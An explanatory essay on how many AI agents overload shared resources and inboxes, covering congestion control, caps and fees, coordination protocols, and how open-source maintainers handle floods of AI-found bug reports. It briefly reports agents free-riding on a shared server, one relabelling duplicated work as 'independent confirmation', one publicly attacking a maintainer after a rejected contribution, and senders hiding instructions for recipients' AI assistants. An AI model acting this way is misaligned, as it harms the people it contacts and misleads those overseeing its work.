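Refusing a request does not get rid of it if the sender tries again. The best-known example predates the web and comes from how computers send data over the internet. They divide the data into packets, and the sender waits for the receiver to acknowledge each one. If no acknowledgement comes in time, the sender assumes the packet was lost and sends it again.

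Resending a packet when its acknowledgement is late makes sense if the packet was lost. When the network is merely busy, the first copy may still be waiting in a queue, and the second copy makes the queue longer. More acknowledgements then arrive late, so more computers resend. The network may end up carrying mostly duplicates of packets that were never lost.

In October 1986, the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards away, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40, as Jacobson recounts in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*. A 1,000-character email would have taken more than three minutes to send instead of a quarter of a second. It was the first of a series of such collapses.

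No owner would have noticed their computer misbehaving. In a later version of *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson and Karels (1988) traced much of the trouble to how programmers had implemented communication protocols. The "obvious" methods could respond to congestion in exactly the wrong way.

Jacobson's remedy made each sender adjust to the network. Once a connection is running steadily, a new packet should enter only when an old one has left. A new connection starts with a limit of one packet and raises its limit by one for each acknowledgement, so it sends 1, 2, 4, then 8 packets. If packets go missing, it slows down sharply. This needed no central controller, which would have been hard to impose on a network with many owners.

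Outreach works in much the same way. The AI Village's agents sent charities reminders the day after their first emails. A recipient may not reply because they are overloaded or because the email was lost, and a sender that always assumes the email was lost adds the most work for the people who are already furthest behind.

### Limits that adapt

The simplest adjustment is exponential backoff, in which an agent waits longer after each refusal, for example 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8. On its own, this doesn't spread out agents that were refused at the same moment. If a server refuses 100 agents at once, all 100 retry together after 1 second and, if refused again, after 2 more. Each agent should therefore wait a random time, up to the current backoff delay. When that delay is 8 seconds, about 12 or 13 agents retry each second.

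Many systems also limit how often a sender may retry, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that this is not enough when many requests fail together. If 1,000 requests fail and each may retry three times, the struggling system can receive 3,000 more. A retry budget instead caps retries as a share of all traffic. At 10%, a system that handles 1,000 new requests a minute would get at most about 100 retries a minute. WhatsApp is stricter, telling businesses to wait at least 24 hours before trying again to reach someone who is over their limit. If they retry sooner, it may block further attempts to reach that person for up to a day.

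Backoff handles each refused request separately. A sender that makes many requests can also adjust its overall rate through additive increase and multiplicative decrease. It raises the rate by a fixed amount while there is no congestion and cuts it by a fixed proportion when there is.

The combination tends to even out the shares. Suppose two senders use a system that can handle 100 requests a minute, one sending 70 and the other 20. Each adds 5 a minute until the total passes 100, with one sending 80 and the other 30. Both then halve their rates, to 40 and 15. This narrows the gap between them from 50 to 25, and each later cut halves it again. If they cut by equal amounts instead, the gap would stay at 50.

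Two systems apply this rule to AI agents. *HiveMind* (2026) manages agents that share one rate-limited connection to a model provider. It limits how many requests they may have in progress, based on how quickly responses arrive. By default, it raises this limit by half a request at each step and halves it when responses are too slow. *CONCUR* (2026) adjusts how many agents may run at once, based on how full their shared memory is.

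All of this depends on a signal that something is wrong. Early internet software used lost packets as that signal. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes the later, and at first controversial, idea of treating longer delays as a warning that loss is about to start. Senders get neither signal from an inbox. The closest equivalent is probably a fall in the share of messages opened or answered, which WhatsApp uses, but an agent that writes to each person only once will not see it. Only someone who can see many messages to the same recipient could apply such a rule to email.

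The rule also depends on senders following it, and an agent that ignores it gains at the expense of those that follow it. Anthropic therefore enforces a similar rule on its own servers. Besides ordinary limits, it has ramp limits, which let an organisation exceed its highest recent use of a model by only a fixed step each minute. An organisation that starts a thousand agents at once will have requests refused even if it is well below its ordinary limit.

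### When asking for too much pays

A system can also respond to excess demand by giving everyone less. Huang and colleagues tested this in another experiment, in which five agents shared a server. The agents handled images, text, video, code and voice, and each did better work the more computing power it got. In every round, each agent requested between 2 and 8 units. If the requests totaled 20 or less, each agent got what it requested. Otherwise, the server multiplied every request by (20 ÷ total)².

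Five requests of 4 add up to 20, so each agent gets 4. Five requests of 8 add up to 40, and (20 ÷ 40)² is a quarter, so each gets only 2. By asking for twice as much, the agents end up with half. Yet each agent still does better by asking for 8, whatever the others do:

| The other four each request | Agent gets if it requests 4 | Agent gets if it requests 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

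In the top row, the agent that asks for 8 gains 1.6 units, and the other four lose about 1.2 each.

Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions. One told each agent to put its own work first and avoiding overloading the server second. Another reversed that order, and the last gave both goals without ranking them. The agents played five rounds, and after each they received a report on how much computing power they had received and lost. The server was more efficient when the agents were told to put it first or were given no ranking than when they were told to put their own work first. But none of the three sets of instructions stopped the overloading. Some agents kept their requests high and left it to the others to cut back.

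These agents had rival interests, like the herders on the common pasture, so their behaviour is less surprising than that of Heng's team, which overspent a budget it was supposed to share. The throttling rule made matters worse by penalising every agent in proportion to its request, even those that asked for a fair amount. If the server instead guaranteed each agent its first 4 units and shared out only what others had left unused, an agent could ask for 8 without taking anything from the rest. Huang and colleagues also concluded that changing the prompts only partly solves the problem and that hard limits may be necessary.

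### Caps or prices?

A platform could charge for each message instead of limiting the number. If it knew what every message was worth to its sender, it could get the same result either way. For example, it could let 15 messages through to one person by setting a cap of 15 or a fee that only 15 senders would pay. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which method works better when the regulator doesn't know what the messages are worth. The platform can still fix the number with a cap, but with a fee the number depends on how many senders choose to pay.

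Suppose the platform charges 50 cents per message and expects 15 messages, but 40 senders pay. If the reader abandons the inbox at the 20th message, the fee has failed and a cap of 15 would have been much better. If instead each message takes a minute of the reader's time, worth 50 cents however many arrive, the fee has worked well. Every message that got through was worth more to its sender than it cost the reader, and a cap of 15 would have blocked 25 of them.

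In a simple version of Weitzman's model, adapted to messages, the average advantage of a fee over a cap is

σ²(b − h) / 2b²

Here b is how fast the value of one more message to its sender falls as messages increase, and h is how fast the harm from one more message rises. The variance σ² measures how wrong the platform tends to be about what messages are worth. If it is typically wrong by 10 cents, σ² is 100. When b is 2 cents, the fee is better by an average of 12.5 cents if h is 1 cent, and the cap is better by an average of 50 cents if h is 6 cents. More uncertainty increases the loss from choosing the wrong method but does not change which method is better.

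A fee also has to be large enough to deter agents. A 1 in 100 chance of a $20 job is worth 20 cents on average, so the agent will ignore a 1-cent fee and pay anything up to 20 cents. iLands already charged its agents, but the price reflected the cost of computing and didn't depend on whether the recipient was Sebo or somebody who had received no messages that week. A fee high enough to stop speculative pitches may also stop people with little money from sending useful messages. Somebody also has to decide who should receive the fee.

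Platforms can use both caps and fees. For a single inbox, harm probably rises steeply once the reader starts to fall behind, which favours a per-recipient cap. When thousands of strangers get one message each, each extra message does about as much harm as the last, so a fee may be the better way to restrain the platform's total.

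## How can agents divide the work without repeating it?

Caps and fees apply to messages that agents have already decided to send. If ten agents each spend an hour researching the retired engineer and a cap then blocks nine of their emails, the engineer gets only one email, but nine hours of work are wasted. A coordination protocol is a set of rules by which agents decide who does what and learn what the others have done. It avoids this waste by settling who will write to whom before the research starts. In the examples below, the hospital's ten agents have a list of 500 possible donors, each of whom should get one email.

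### Splitting the list in advance

The simplest protocol is a fixed partition, in which each agent owns part of the list from the start. The fundraising office could give each agent 50 names. If the list keeps growing, the agents can instead use a hash function, a formula that always turns the same text into the same random-looking number. Each agent hashes a donor's name, and the last digit of the result is the number of the agent that owns that donor. If the engineer's name gives 48,213, only agent 3 may write. Every agent can work this out without exchanging messages with the others.

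The shares are slightly uneven, typically between about 40 and 60 donors each. A bigger weakness is that the partition can't respond to events. If agent 3 crashes, its donors get no emails, and the other agents can't tell. If the office adds an eleventh agent and the formula switches to the remainder after dividing by 11, about 91% of donors get a new owner, though more elaborate formulas move only about one in eleven. Unless the agents also keep a record of past emails, the new owners may write to people the old ones have already emailed.

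Dividing the work also works only if agents keep to their assigned parts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) divides a program so that no two agents edit the same part at once, but leaves open whether language models will respect their assignments. Its benchmark therefore scores whether agents kept to their parts, as well as how much work they wasted.

A central dispatcher is more flexible. It keeps the list, assigns donors to agents, receives their reports, and can reassign an agent's donors if that agent stops responding. But if the dispatcher stops, no agent gets new work, and if its instructions are vague, the agents may still repeat each other's work.

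Both problems appeared in the research system that Anthropic described in June 2025, in which a lead agent splits a question among subagents that search at the same time. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, early versions launched as many as 50 subagents for simple queries, and the subagents distracted one another with too many updates. Short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage, also led to duplicate searches. In one case, one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules for matching the number of agents to the question, starting with a single agent for simple fact-finding.

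On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But teams used about 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many, so some of the improvement may come from using nearly four times as many tokens. The lead agent also waited for every subagent in a batch to finish before continuing, so one slow search could delay the whole team.

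### Bidding for tasks

A dispatcher may not know which agent is best placed to do a task. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, let the agents tell it. The protocol was designed for networks of processors that share no memory, and it works like this:

1. An agent with a task becomes its manager and announces it, with a short description, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline.
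2. Each agent that meets the conditions ranks the task against others it has heard about, and may bid when it is free.
3. The manager ranks the bids. It can award the task as soon as it gets a satisfactory bid or wait for better ones.
4. The winner does the work and reports back. It can also split the task and become the manager of the parts.

Smith simulated a network that tracked vehicles across a wide area. In one exchange, a processor asked for help collecting signals in its region. A sensor station sent a bid with its position and a list of three sensors, and the processor gave it a contract to use two of them. In the hospital's case, an agent that had already read the engineer's patents could say so in its bid.

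No agent is permanently in charge, so losing one manager affects only the tasks it was managing. But the agents must exchange many messages. For each donor, the manager sends nine announcements, receives up to nine bids, awards the task and gets a report, for a total of up to 20 messages. Smith reduced this number by stating who was eligible, so that ineligible agents don't bid, and by addressing announcements only to likely candidates. If the manager knows three suitable agents and contacts only them, the total falls to at most eight.

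Bidding has two weaknesses for outreach. Choosing the right agent depends on useful bids, but ten copies of one model may all describe themselves as ideal for contacting the engineer. Bidding also doesn't show whether another agent has announced the same task. If agents 2 and 6 both find the engineer and each invite bids, two different agents may win and both write to the engineer.

### A claim on the engineer

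A claim is a record that one agent has reserved a task or recipient, usually temporarily. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a simple version from February 2026. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Before starting a task, an agent put a text file named after the task in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that combined their work, forced the second to pick another. Each agent removed its file when it finished.

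An agent that crashes can't remove its file. During Carlini's project, one agent accidentally ran a command that shut down its own process. If a crashed agent's claim never expires, the others may avoid a task that nobody is doing. Claims therefore usually have a time limit, which is 30 minutes in this example.

| Time | What happens | Record for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Agent 4 claims the engineer | Claim 1, agent 4, until 9:30 |
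| 9:05 | Agent 7 tries to claim the engineer, fails, and takes another donor | No change |
| 9:10 | Agent 4 crashes | No change |
| 9:30 | Claim 1 expires | Free, but no result from agent 4 |
| 9:32 | Agent 7 claims the engineer | Claim 2, agent 7, until 10:02 |
| 9:40 | Agent 7 sends the email | Contacted by agent 7 at 9:40 |

At 9:05, the database has to check and change the record in one atomic step, or both agents could succeed. Before sending anything at 9:40, agent 7 also has to find out whether agent 4 sent its email before crashing. It can look in the team's Sent folder. If it still can't tell, it should probably count the email as sent and not contact the engineer.

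A slow agent looks the same as a crashed one. If agent 4 had only been waiting for a web page and resumed at 9:45, it would still have its draft and could send a second email. The mail system can prevent this by requiring each email to include the number of a current claim. Claim 1 has expired, so the system would reject agent 4's email.

If the time limit on a claim is too short, agents lose donors they are still working on, but a week-long limit can leave a donor waiting for a week after an agent crashes. A working agent can instead renew a short claim every few minutes, so the claim soon lapses if the agent stops.

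Now suppose the engineer is on the list twice, once with a home address and once with an old work address. If the record files claims by address, agents 4 and 7 can each hold a valid claim and write to the same person. Hashing the addresses would have the same flaw. The office needs one entry per person, perhaps made by matching names and telephone numbers. But a father and son who share a name and telephone number might look like one person, and the son would never hear from the hospital. That is probably a better mistake than writing to one person twice if the letter is a fundraising appeal, but a worse one if it is a safety warning.

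Even with one entry per person, two people at the same organisation may each have to refuse the same request, as apparently happened at Heifer International in the AI Village.

Claims prevent agents from crowding a target, but agents can still waste attempts on targets that are already claimed. If all ten agents start at the top of the same list and move down one place each time a claim is refused, they need 55 attempts (10 + 9 + … + 1) to get one donor each. If each starts at a random place among the 500 donors, they will usually need only ten.

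### Records that nobody reads

If an agent's claim on a task disappears when the work is done, it prevents two agents from doing the task at the same time, but not one after the other. To prevent that repetition, the team needs a contact log that agents check before writing to someone and update afterwards.

*Before the Pull Request* (2026) measured the combined effect of claims and a shared record of completed work in a simulation with 32 agents working on a common pool of tasks. When agents chose tasks freely, 78% of the tasks they completed had already been done. When they used claims and the shared record, none had. Useful output rose from 2.33 to 8.00 on the paper's scale, and conflicting edits fell from 410 to 48.

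The agents in that simulation were simple programs that always followed the rules, but language models may not check the log at the right moment. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines two coding agents that shared a log of attempts while rewriting a software library. Agent B read the log only at the start of its session. Agent A then submitted a change, and about two minutes later B submitted the same one, with the same score. When the agents noticed, B filed its version as an independent confirmation. B also posted a note claiming that line of work so that its teammates would avoid it, but the agents' work overlapped again because the other agent would see the note only if it reopened the right file. In the paper's own system, an adviser agent assigns the work.

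Kozobarich found that agents in the AI Village kept exhaustive records but failed to return to them. They wrote guides for new agents without directing new agents to them, and they documented lessons that they later had to learn again. They kept doing this even when they could search the Village's history. She compares the Village with TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents could leave written artifacts for others. The artifacts made shared knowledge more stable only when later agents read, changed and combined them.

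The agents' own memories can't replace a log, because a Village agent periodically condenses its memory and may lose details. If the summary leaves out an email the agent has already sent, the agent may send it again.

Telling agents to read the log is therefore a weak safeguard, much like showing Heng's teams their command count. Building the check into the email tool is better. When an agent tries to write to the engineer, the tool looks up the log and blocks the email if somebody has already written.

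### Forty-five agents with a forum

Agents can also divide the work by talking to one another instead of being assigned tasks. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 by having agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It gave 45 agents the same instructions, a computer each and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents worked independently under a fixed partition, each in a part of the code that Anthropic had chosen. The table shows the results for Claude Mythos Preview.

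| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in core code per million tokens | About 5 | 3.2 |

The forum team found almost 13 times as many flaws, but it used about four times as many tokens. It could also search anywhere, while Anthropic had told the independent agents to focus on each project's core directories. About half of the team's flaws were outside those directories. When only flaws in the core code are counted, the two groups' rates of flaws per token are much closer, and Anthropic considers them comparable. The figure of about 5 is rough, partly because it includes tokens the team used outside the core code.

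So the experiment is weak evidence that talking makes agents more efficient at the same task, and better evidence that they benefit from choosing where to look. The agents in the forum team built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and went where they expected to find the most. But they missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. A fixed partition can send agents to places they would not have chosen themselves.

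Finding flaws is easy to divide because one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game, which is harder to divide because the parts have to fit together. Agents submitted their changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge code into the main version. Anthropic measured what share of these the teams had merged by the end of 12 hours, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

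| Claude model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Very few in large teams | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In teams of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were closed. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, in effect creating a fixed partition. A high merge rate therefore doesn't prove that agents can work together. Only Sonnet 5 shared code and merged most of it, and even its games were bad.

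It made little difference whether Anthropic simply told the agents to form groups, prescribed roles such as artistic direction and play-testing, or appointed one agent as chief executive to hand out assignments. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that when teams chose their own assignments, agents often edited the same file at the same time and silently overwrote one another's work.

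### Sixteen agents and one bug

The agents that built the compiler divided their work easily at first, because the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests and each agent could take a different one. Once it passed 99% of them, each agent worked on getting a different small program to compile. Then they tried to compile the Linux operating system, which Carlini describes as one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

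A better claim system would have stopped the overwriting, but 15 agents would still have had nothing useful to do, so Carlini created more tasks. He compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If Linux then worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, an agent could narrow down the cause by compiling more of those files with GCC. Each agent tested a different selection, so they could find and fix different bugs at the same time.

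In two weeks, the team wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of almost $20,000. Claiming tasks didn't prevent all duplication, because language models often rewrite functions that already exist elsewhere in the code. Carlini assigned one agent to find and combine the copies. Agents can repair duplicate code this way, but they can't combine ten emails after the engineer has read them.

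If only one person is worth writing to, outreach has no equivalent of the GCC method. One agent should write and the other nine should stop, which agents find difficult. Kozobarich reports that when a goal is open-ended, the Village's agents invent their own criteria for being finished, and often choose the wrong ones.

### At least half the best result

Suppose there is no dispatcher and each agent chooses the donor with whom it can add most to the team's total. Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved that choices of this kind reach at least half the best possible total under certain conditions. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, set them out in a form that amounts to the following:

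- An extra action never lowers the team's total.
- An action adds no more when others have already done more. This property, a form of diminishing returns, is called submodularity.
- Each agent's reward is at least what the team would lose if that agent dropped out.
- The agents' rewards add up to no more than the team's total.
- The agents have reached a stable outcome, in which none of them could get a larger reward by changing its choice alone.

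An agent's marginal contribution is the amount the team would lose without that agent. Using it as the reward meets the third condition by definition, and diminishing returns ensure the fourth.

An example adapted from *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2024) shows how agents can lose almost half of the money they could have raised. Agent A can write to a baker, who would give $100, or to an engineer, who would give $101. Agent B can write to the engineer or to a student, who would give $1. A second email to the same donor raises nothing. Agent A chooses first and writes to the engineer, so Agent B writes to the student, and together they raise $102. Neither agent could raise the total by switching alone. But if A had written to the baker and B to the engineer, they would have raised $201.

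The guarantee improves if repeated work still adds something. The agents reach at least 1/(1 + c) of the best total, where c measures how sharply returns diminish. If a second email adds nothing, c is 1 and the agents are guaranteed half of the best total. If every further email adds at least half as much as the first, c is at most 0.5 and they are guaranteed at least two-thirds.

Changing the rewards can also help. Suppose the second agent to choose a donor gets credit for half the donation. Agent B now prefers the engineer, who brings it $50.50 in credit, to the student. Agent A then does better by switching to the baker, and the team raises the full $201. According to *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021), Gairing proved that for problems like this one, in which repeats add nothing, the best guarantee from any such reward scheme is 1 − 1/e, or about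 63%.

But this works only if the agents finish choosing before they send anything. After the first round, A and B had both picked the engineer. If they had sent their emails then, the engineer would have received two and the baker none. Konda and colleagues proved that rewards designed for the best final outcome can produce arbitrarily bad results if the agents stop early. They also proved that, when repeats add nothing, no reward scheme can guarantee more than half the best total after any fixed number of rounds.

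For aggregate side effects, the main problem is that the total in these examples counts how much the reached donors give but not the burden on recipients. A second email to the engineer neither raises nor lowers the total. If the engineer were the only donor the agents could email, all ten could do so and the team would still get a perfect score. Once the total includes the minute it takes to read each email, an extra email can lower it. That breaks the first condition, so Vetta's guarantee of a half no longer holds.

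### What coordination costs

If nothing goes wrong, the ten agents need the following number of messages to cover 500 donors, counting replies.

| Protocol | Messages |
|---|---|
| Fixed partition | None, once the agents know the rule |
| Dispatcher, 50 donors at a time | 20 |
| Dispatcher, one donor at a time | 1,000 |
| Claims | 1,500 |
| Contact log | 1,500 |
| Bidding | 10,000 |

A claim takes three messages: a request, an answer and a report that the email has been sent. Checking and updating a log also takes three. If ordinary software handles these steps, even 1,500 database entries take very little computing. Bids take more, because one language model has to write each bid and another has to read it. Agents may also have to wait for one another's claims. *CodeCRDT* (2025) tries to avoid this wait by having agents watch a shared document as it changes and skip whatever is finished,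 without messages or locks. Compared with working in sequence, this made code run 25% better but lowered its quality by 7.7%.

Agents that talk freely can spend more effort on coordination than on the task. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents wrote a constitution to guide how they made policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating the process than making policy.

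Like a dispatcher, a shared record is a single point of failure. If the database of claims goes down, the agents must either stop sending appeals or continue without it. Stopping is usually safer for outreach, because the hospital can send an appeal tomorrow but can't take back a duplicate. A fixed partition has no single point of failure, but if one agent fails, no other agent covers its share.

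The hospital would probably need only a fixed partition or a simple claim system, plus a contact log that the email tool checks automatically. Bidding makes sense only when agents differ so much that choosing the right one justifies sending 20 messages. When collisions are rare and do little harm, it may be better not to coordinate. If two agents occasionally call the same garage to ask when it closes, preventing the second call could take longer than the minute it wastes.

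All of these protocols need at least an agreed rule, which agents with different owners may not have. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) introduces 155 programming tasks to study agents that work for different people and have made no arrangements beforehand. For example, several agents may replace the same sorting step with versions that each work alone but conflict when combined. The ten supporters' assistants are in a similar position, but their conflict appears in the engineer's inbox rather than in code.

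### When no message is a repeat

Removing duplicates doesn't reduce the number of messages if every message is different. Suppose the hospital's agents have ten different messages for the engineer, such as news of an open day, a request for old equipment and an invitation to mentor a trainee. If each agent claims a topic, all ten claims are valid and the engineer gets ten emails. If agents claim people instead, the engineer gets only one email, but the claim then acts as a limit per recipient and blocks nine messages that aren't duplicates.

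Anthropic's search for software flaws shows how large such a load could become. The forum team found 266 flaws in 15 projects, about 18 per project, and all were judged real and new. The independent agents found between one and two per project. If the team had reported everything at once, a maintainer with time to fix five flaws that month would have had about 13 left over, even with no duplicates.

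## What can the people on the receiving end do?

A platform can count the messages its own agents send, but only the recipient and their email provider can see what arrives from every platform. The retired engineer therefore has the best view of the total but can do the least to reduce it. Maintainers of open-source software ran into this problem early because they invite strangers to report flaws.

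### When the bug reports became correct

In March 2026, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* reported that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, but some projects were now getting hundreds at once. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that each report takes two to eight hours. At that rate, three reports take 6 to 24 hours, and two hundred take at least 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

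Many of these reports were wrong, which makes them a poor example of an aggregate side effect. At curl, a data-transfer tool that runs in phones, cars and televisions, lead developer Daniel Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of the security reports in 2025 were legitimate. But in October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. He added that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI to some extent, though this doesn't show how many came from agents acting alone.

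Meanwhile, the number of reports kept rising. Stenberg counted three or four a week in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) and more than one a day in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, he described several days with about ten reports each.

A correct report can take more work than an invented one. Somebody has to reproduce the problem, decide whether an attacker could exploit it, write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code, and warn users. Stenberg put this work at hours to days per report in his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). He also quoted an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour reviewing each one would cost $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

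In November, curl received 45 findings in one email from a scanning service that Anthropic runs and curl had asked to join. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Although 41 of the 45 pointed to something real, AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into. Stenberg passed the findings to his team over several days, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks after the email. By his weekly email of 5 December 2026, another 25 findings had arrived, and the team had put them aside until after its next release.

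Duplicate reports add work without revealing new flaws. Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), says the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week but was getting five to ten a day by early 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most were correct, but every day some of them were duplicates from different people. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guide warns that several researchers regularly find the same bug with AI at about the same time, often on the same day. Similar tools searching the same code tend to find the same bugs, much as the copies chose the same branch name.

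Suppose a report takes 4 hours to assess, and recognising a repeat takes half an hour. Five reports of the same bug then take 6 hours to handle, compared with 4 for a single report. If five maintainers each assess one without noticing the others, the total is 20 hours.

### What the maintainers changed

curl used to pay rewards for valid reports. At the end of January 2026, it stopped paying and moved its reporting from HackerOne, a service for handling security reports, to GitHub. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the inflow had dropped substantially, perhaps partly because of the move. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. By May, reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Ending the rewards may have put off people who sent invented reports in the hope of payment, but it did not stop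 those who had found real problems.

GitHub wrote in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) that projects were being flooded because contributions had become easier to create but not to review. In February 2026, the month the post appeared, GitHub let projects restrict pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off. In June, it added a cap on how many pull requests each outsider may have open at once. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) reported another option, which stops outsiders from opening issues, which people use to report bugs. In October, curl lowered its own cap on pull requests to two per contributor.

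The cap limits unfinished work: an outsider with two open requests can't open a third until one is merged or closed, so the flow tends to follow the maintainers' pace. Jacobson's rule for networks similarly lets a new packet in only when an old one has left. But 100 outsiders can still have 200 requests open at one project, and one outsider can open two at each of several hundred projects. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* acknowledges that the cap doesn't limit an outsider's total across projects and says the company is exploring ways to address this. It quotes maintainers who like the cap but gives no figures on its effect.

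Recipients can also demand proof. The kernel guide requires a reproducer, meaning a way to trigger the bug and confirm that it happens. In May 2026, GitHub began requiring a working demonstration from anyone seeking a reward for finding flaws in its own services. This shifts work from the reader to the sender, and nobody can demonstrate a flaw that doesn't exist. But Stenberg notes that producing a good reproducer now takes only "a prompt or two". The requirement therefore still keeps out false reports, but it limits the number of true ones less than it used to.

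The kernel and curl projects have also moved many reports into the open. The kernel's security list was private, so people couldn't see what others had already reported. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*). Under the kernel guide, reporters should now treat any bug they found with AI as public, but share the reproducer only privately. Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report less serious flaws as public issues (Stenberg 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

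A public list works like a team's contact log, because anyone who finds a bug can see whether somebody has already reported it. It also lets more people help, which increases the capacity to handle reports rather than reducing their number. As of Stenberg's weekly email of 21 November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record. Many of the newcomers had AI help, but Stenberg was spending more of his time reviewing their work. Because attackers can also read the list, curl keeps serious reports private.

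A project could refuse all reports from strangers, but it would lose the good ones. curl published 24 real vulnerabilities with its October release, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 16 October 2026. Attackers with the same tools could have found them too. GitHub concedes that restrictions can most affect first-time contributors acting in good faith, who have had no chance to earn trust.

### Filters, assistants and complaints

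Most people who receive unwanted email rely on a filter, which estimates from a message's wording and origin whether the reader will want it. In *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox*, Kafasis (2026) writes that he used to think a fairly long, well-written email was probably worth a look, because somebody had put effort into it. AI can now write one in seconds, and dozens of unwanted emails a day were overwhelming his filters. Good writing is no longer a sign of a careful sender, so a filter has to assess what the message offers.

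An AI assistant that reads the whole inbox can do some of this. It could notice that ten emails are about the same children's hospital, show the engineer one, and collapse the rest. The engineer would then spend 1 minute instead of 10 and come out 4 minutes ahead. Unlike a claim system, this doesn't require the senders to cooperate, so it also works when they are from ten different companies.

But an assistant will sometimes hide the wrong message. Suppose a project gets 100 reports, of which 11 describe real vulnerabilities, and its assistant discards 90% of the others and 10% of the real ones. That leaves only about 19 reports to read, but the project misses one real vulnerability, which could be the most serious. Senders may also learn to write whatever gets past the assistant, or hide instructions to it in their messages.

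Companies that host mailboxes can act on complaints from many recipients at once. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Outbox Is Your Next Deliverability Incident* (2026) explains that Gmail and Yahoo judge a sender by its domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. A domain that sends at least 5,000 messages a day to consumer inboxes must keep its spam complaint rate below 0.3%, or its mail may stop arriving. This gives a platform a reason to restrain all its agents, since they share the penalty.

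The rule is poor protection against crowding, though, because one person can get far too much email while the platform stays within the limits. If each of iLands' 27,000 agents sent one email a week, the platform would send fewer than 3,900 a day, below the 5,000 mark. Even if the 0.3% limit applied and Jeff Sebo reported all 40 of his emails as spam, those complaints would be only 0.15% of the week's total.

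### Permission before contact, or refusal after it

Under an opt-in rule, a stranger may write only after the recipient has agreed. The AI Village adopted this rule when it banned its agents from sending unsolicited email. Some open-source projects now apply it to code. According to GitHub, Ghostty uses an invitation-only approach, and a system called Vouch requires trusted maintainers to vouch for people before they can take part. If someone would otherwise get 40 unsolicited emails, opt-in blocks all of them without anyone having to count, but that includes any email the recipient would have welcomed but didn't know to ask for.

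A recipient can make an opt-in rule less strict by publishing what they welcome. The engineer's website might invite questions about old patents but not requests for money. The kernel guide goes further, with instructions that require AI assistants to prepare a short plain-text report and find the right maintainers. Such instructions take the recipient almost no effort, but they work only on agents that read them. Axios reported that after Matplotlib, a graph-drawing tool, rejected an agent's contribution, the agent published an attack on the maintainer, then apologised and promised to do better about reading project policies first.

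A stop-contact list lets strangers write to someone until that person refuses. A refusal made through iLands' unsubscribe link can apply to every agent on the platform, so Sebo would not have to refuse 40 times. For this to work, the mail system has to check the list before sending each message, including messages from agents created after the refusal.

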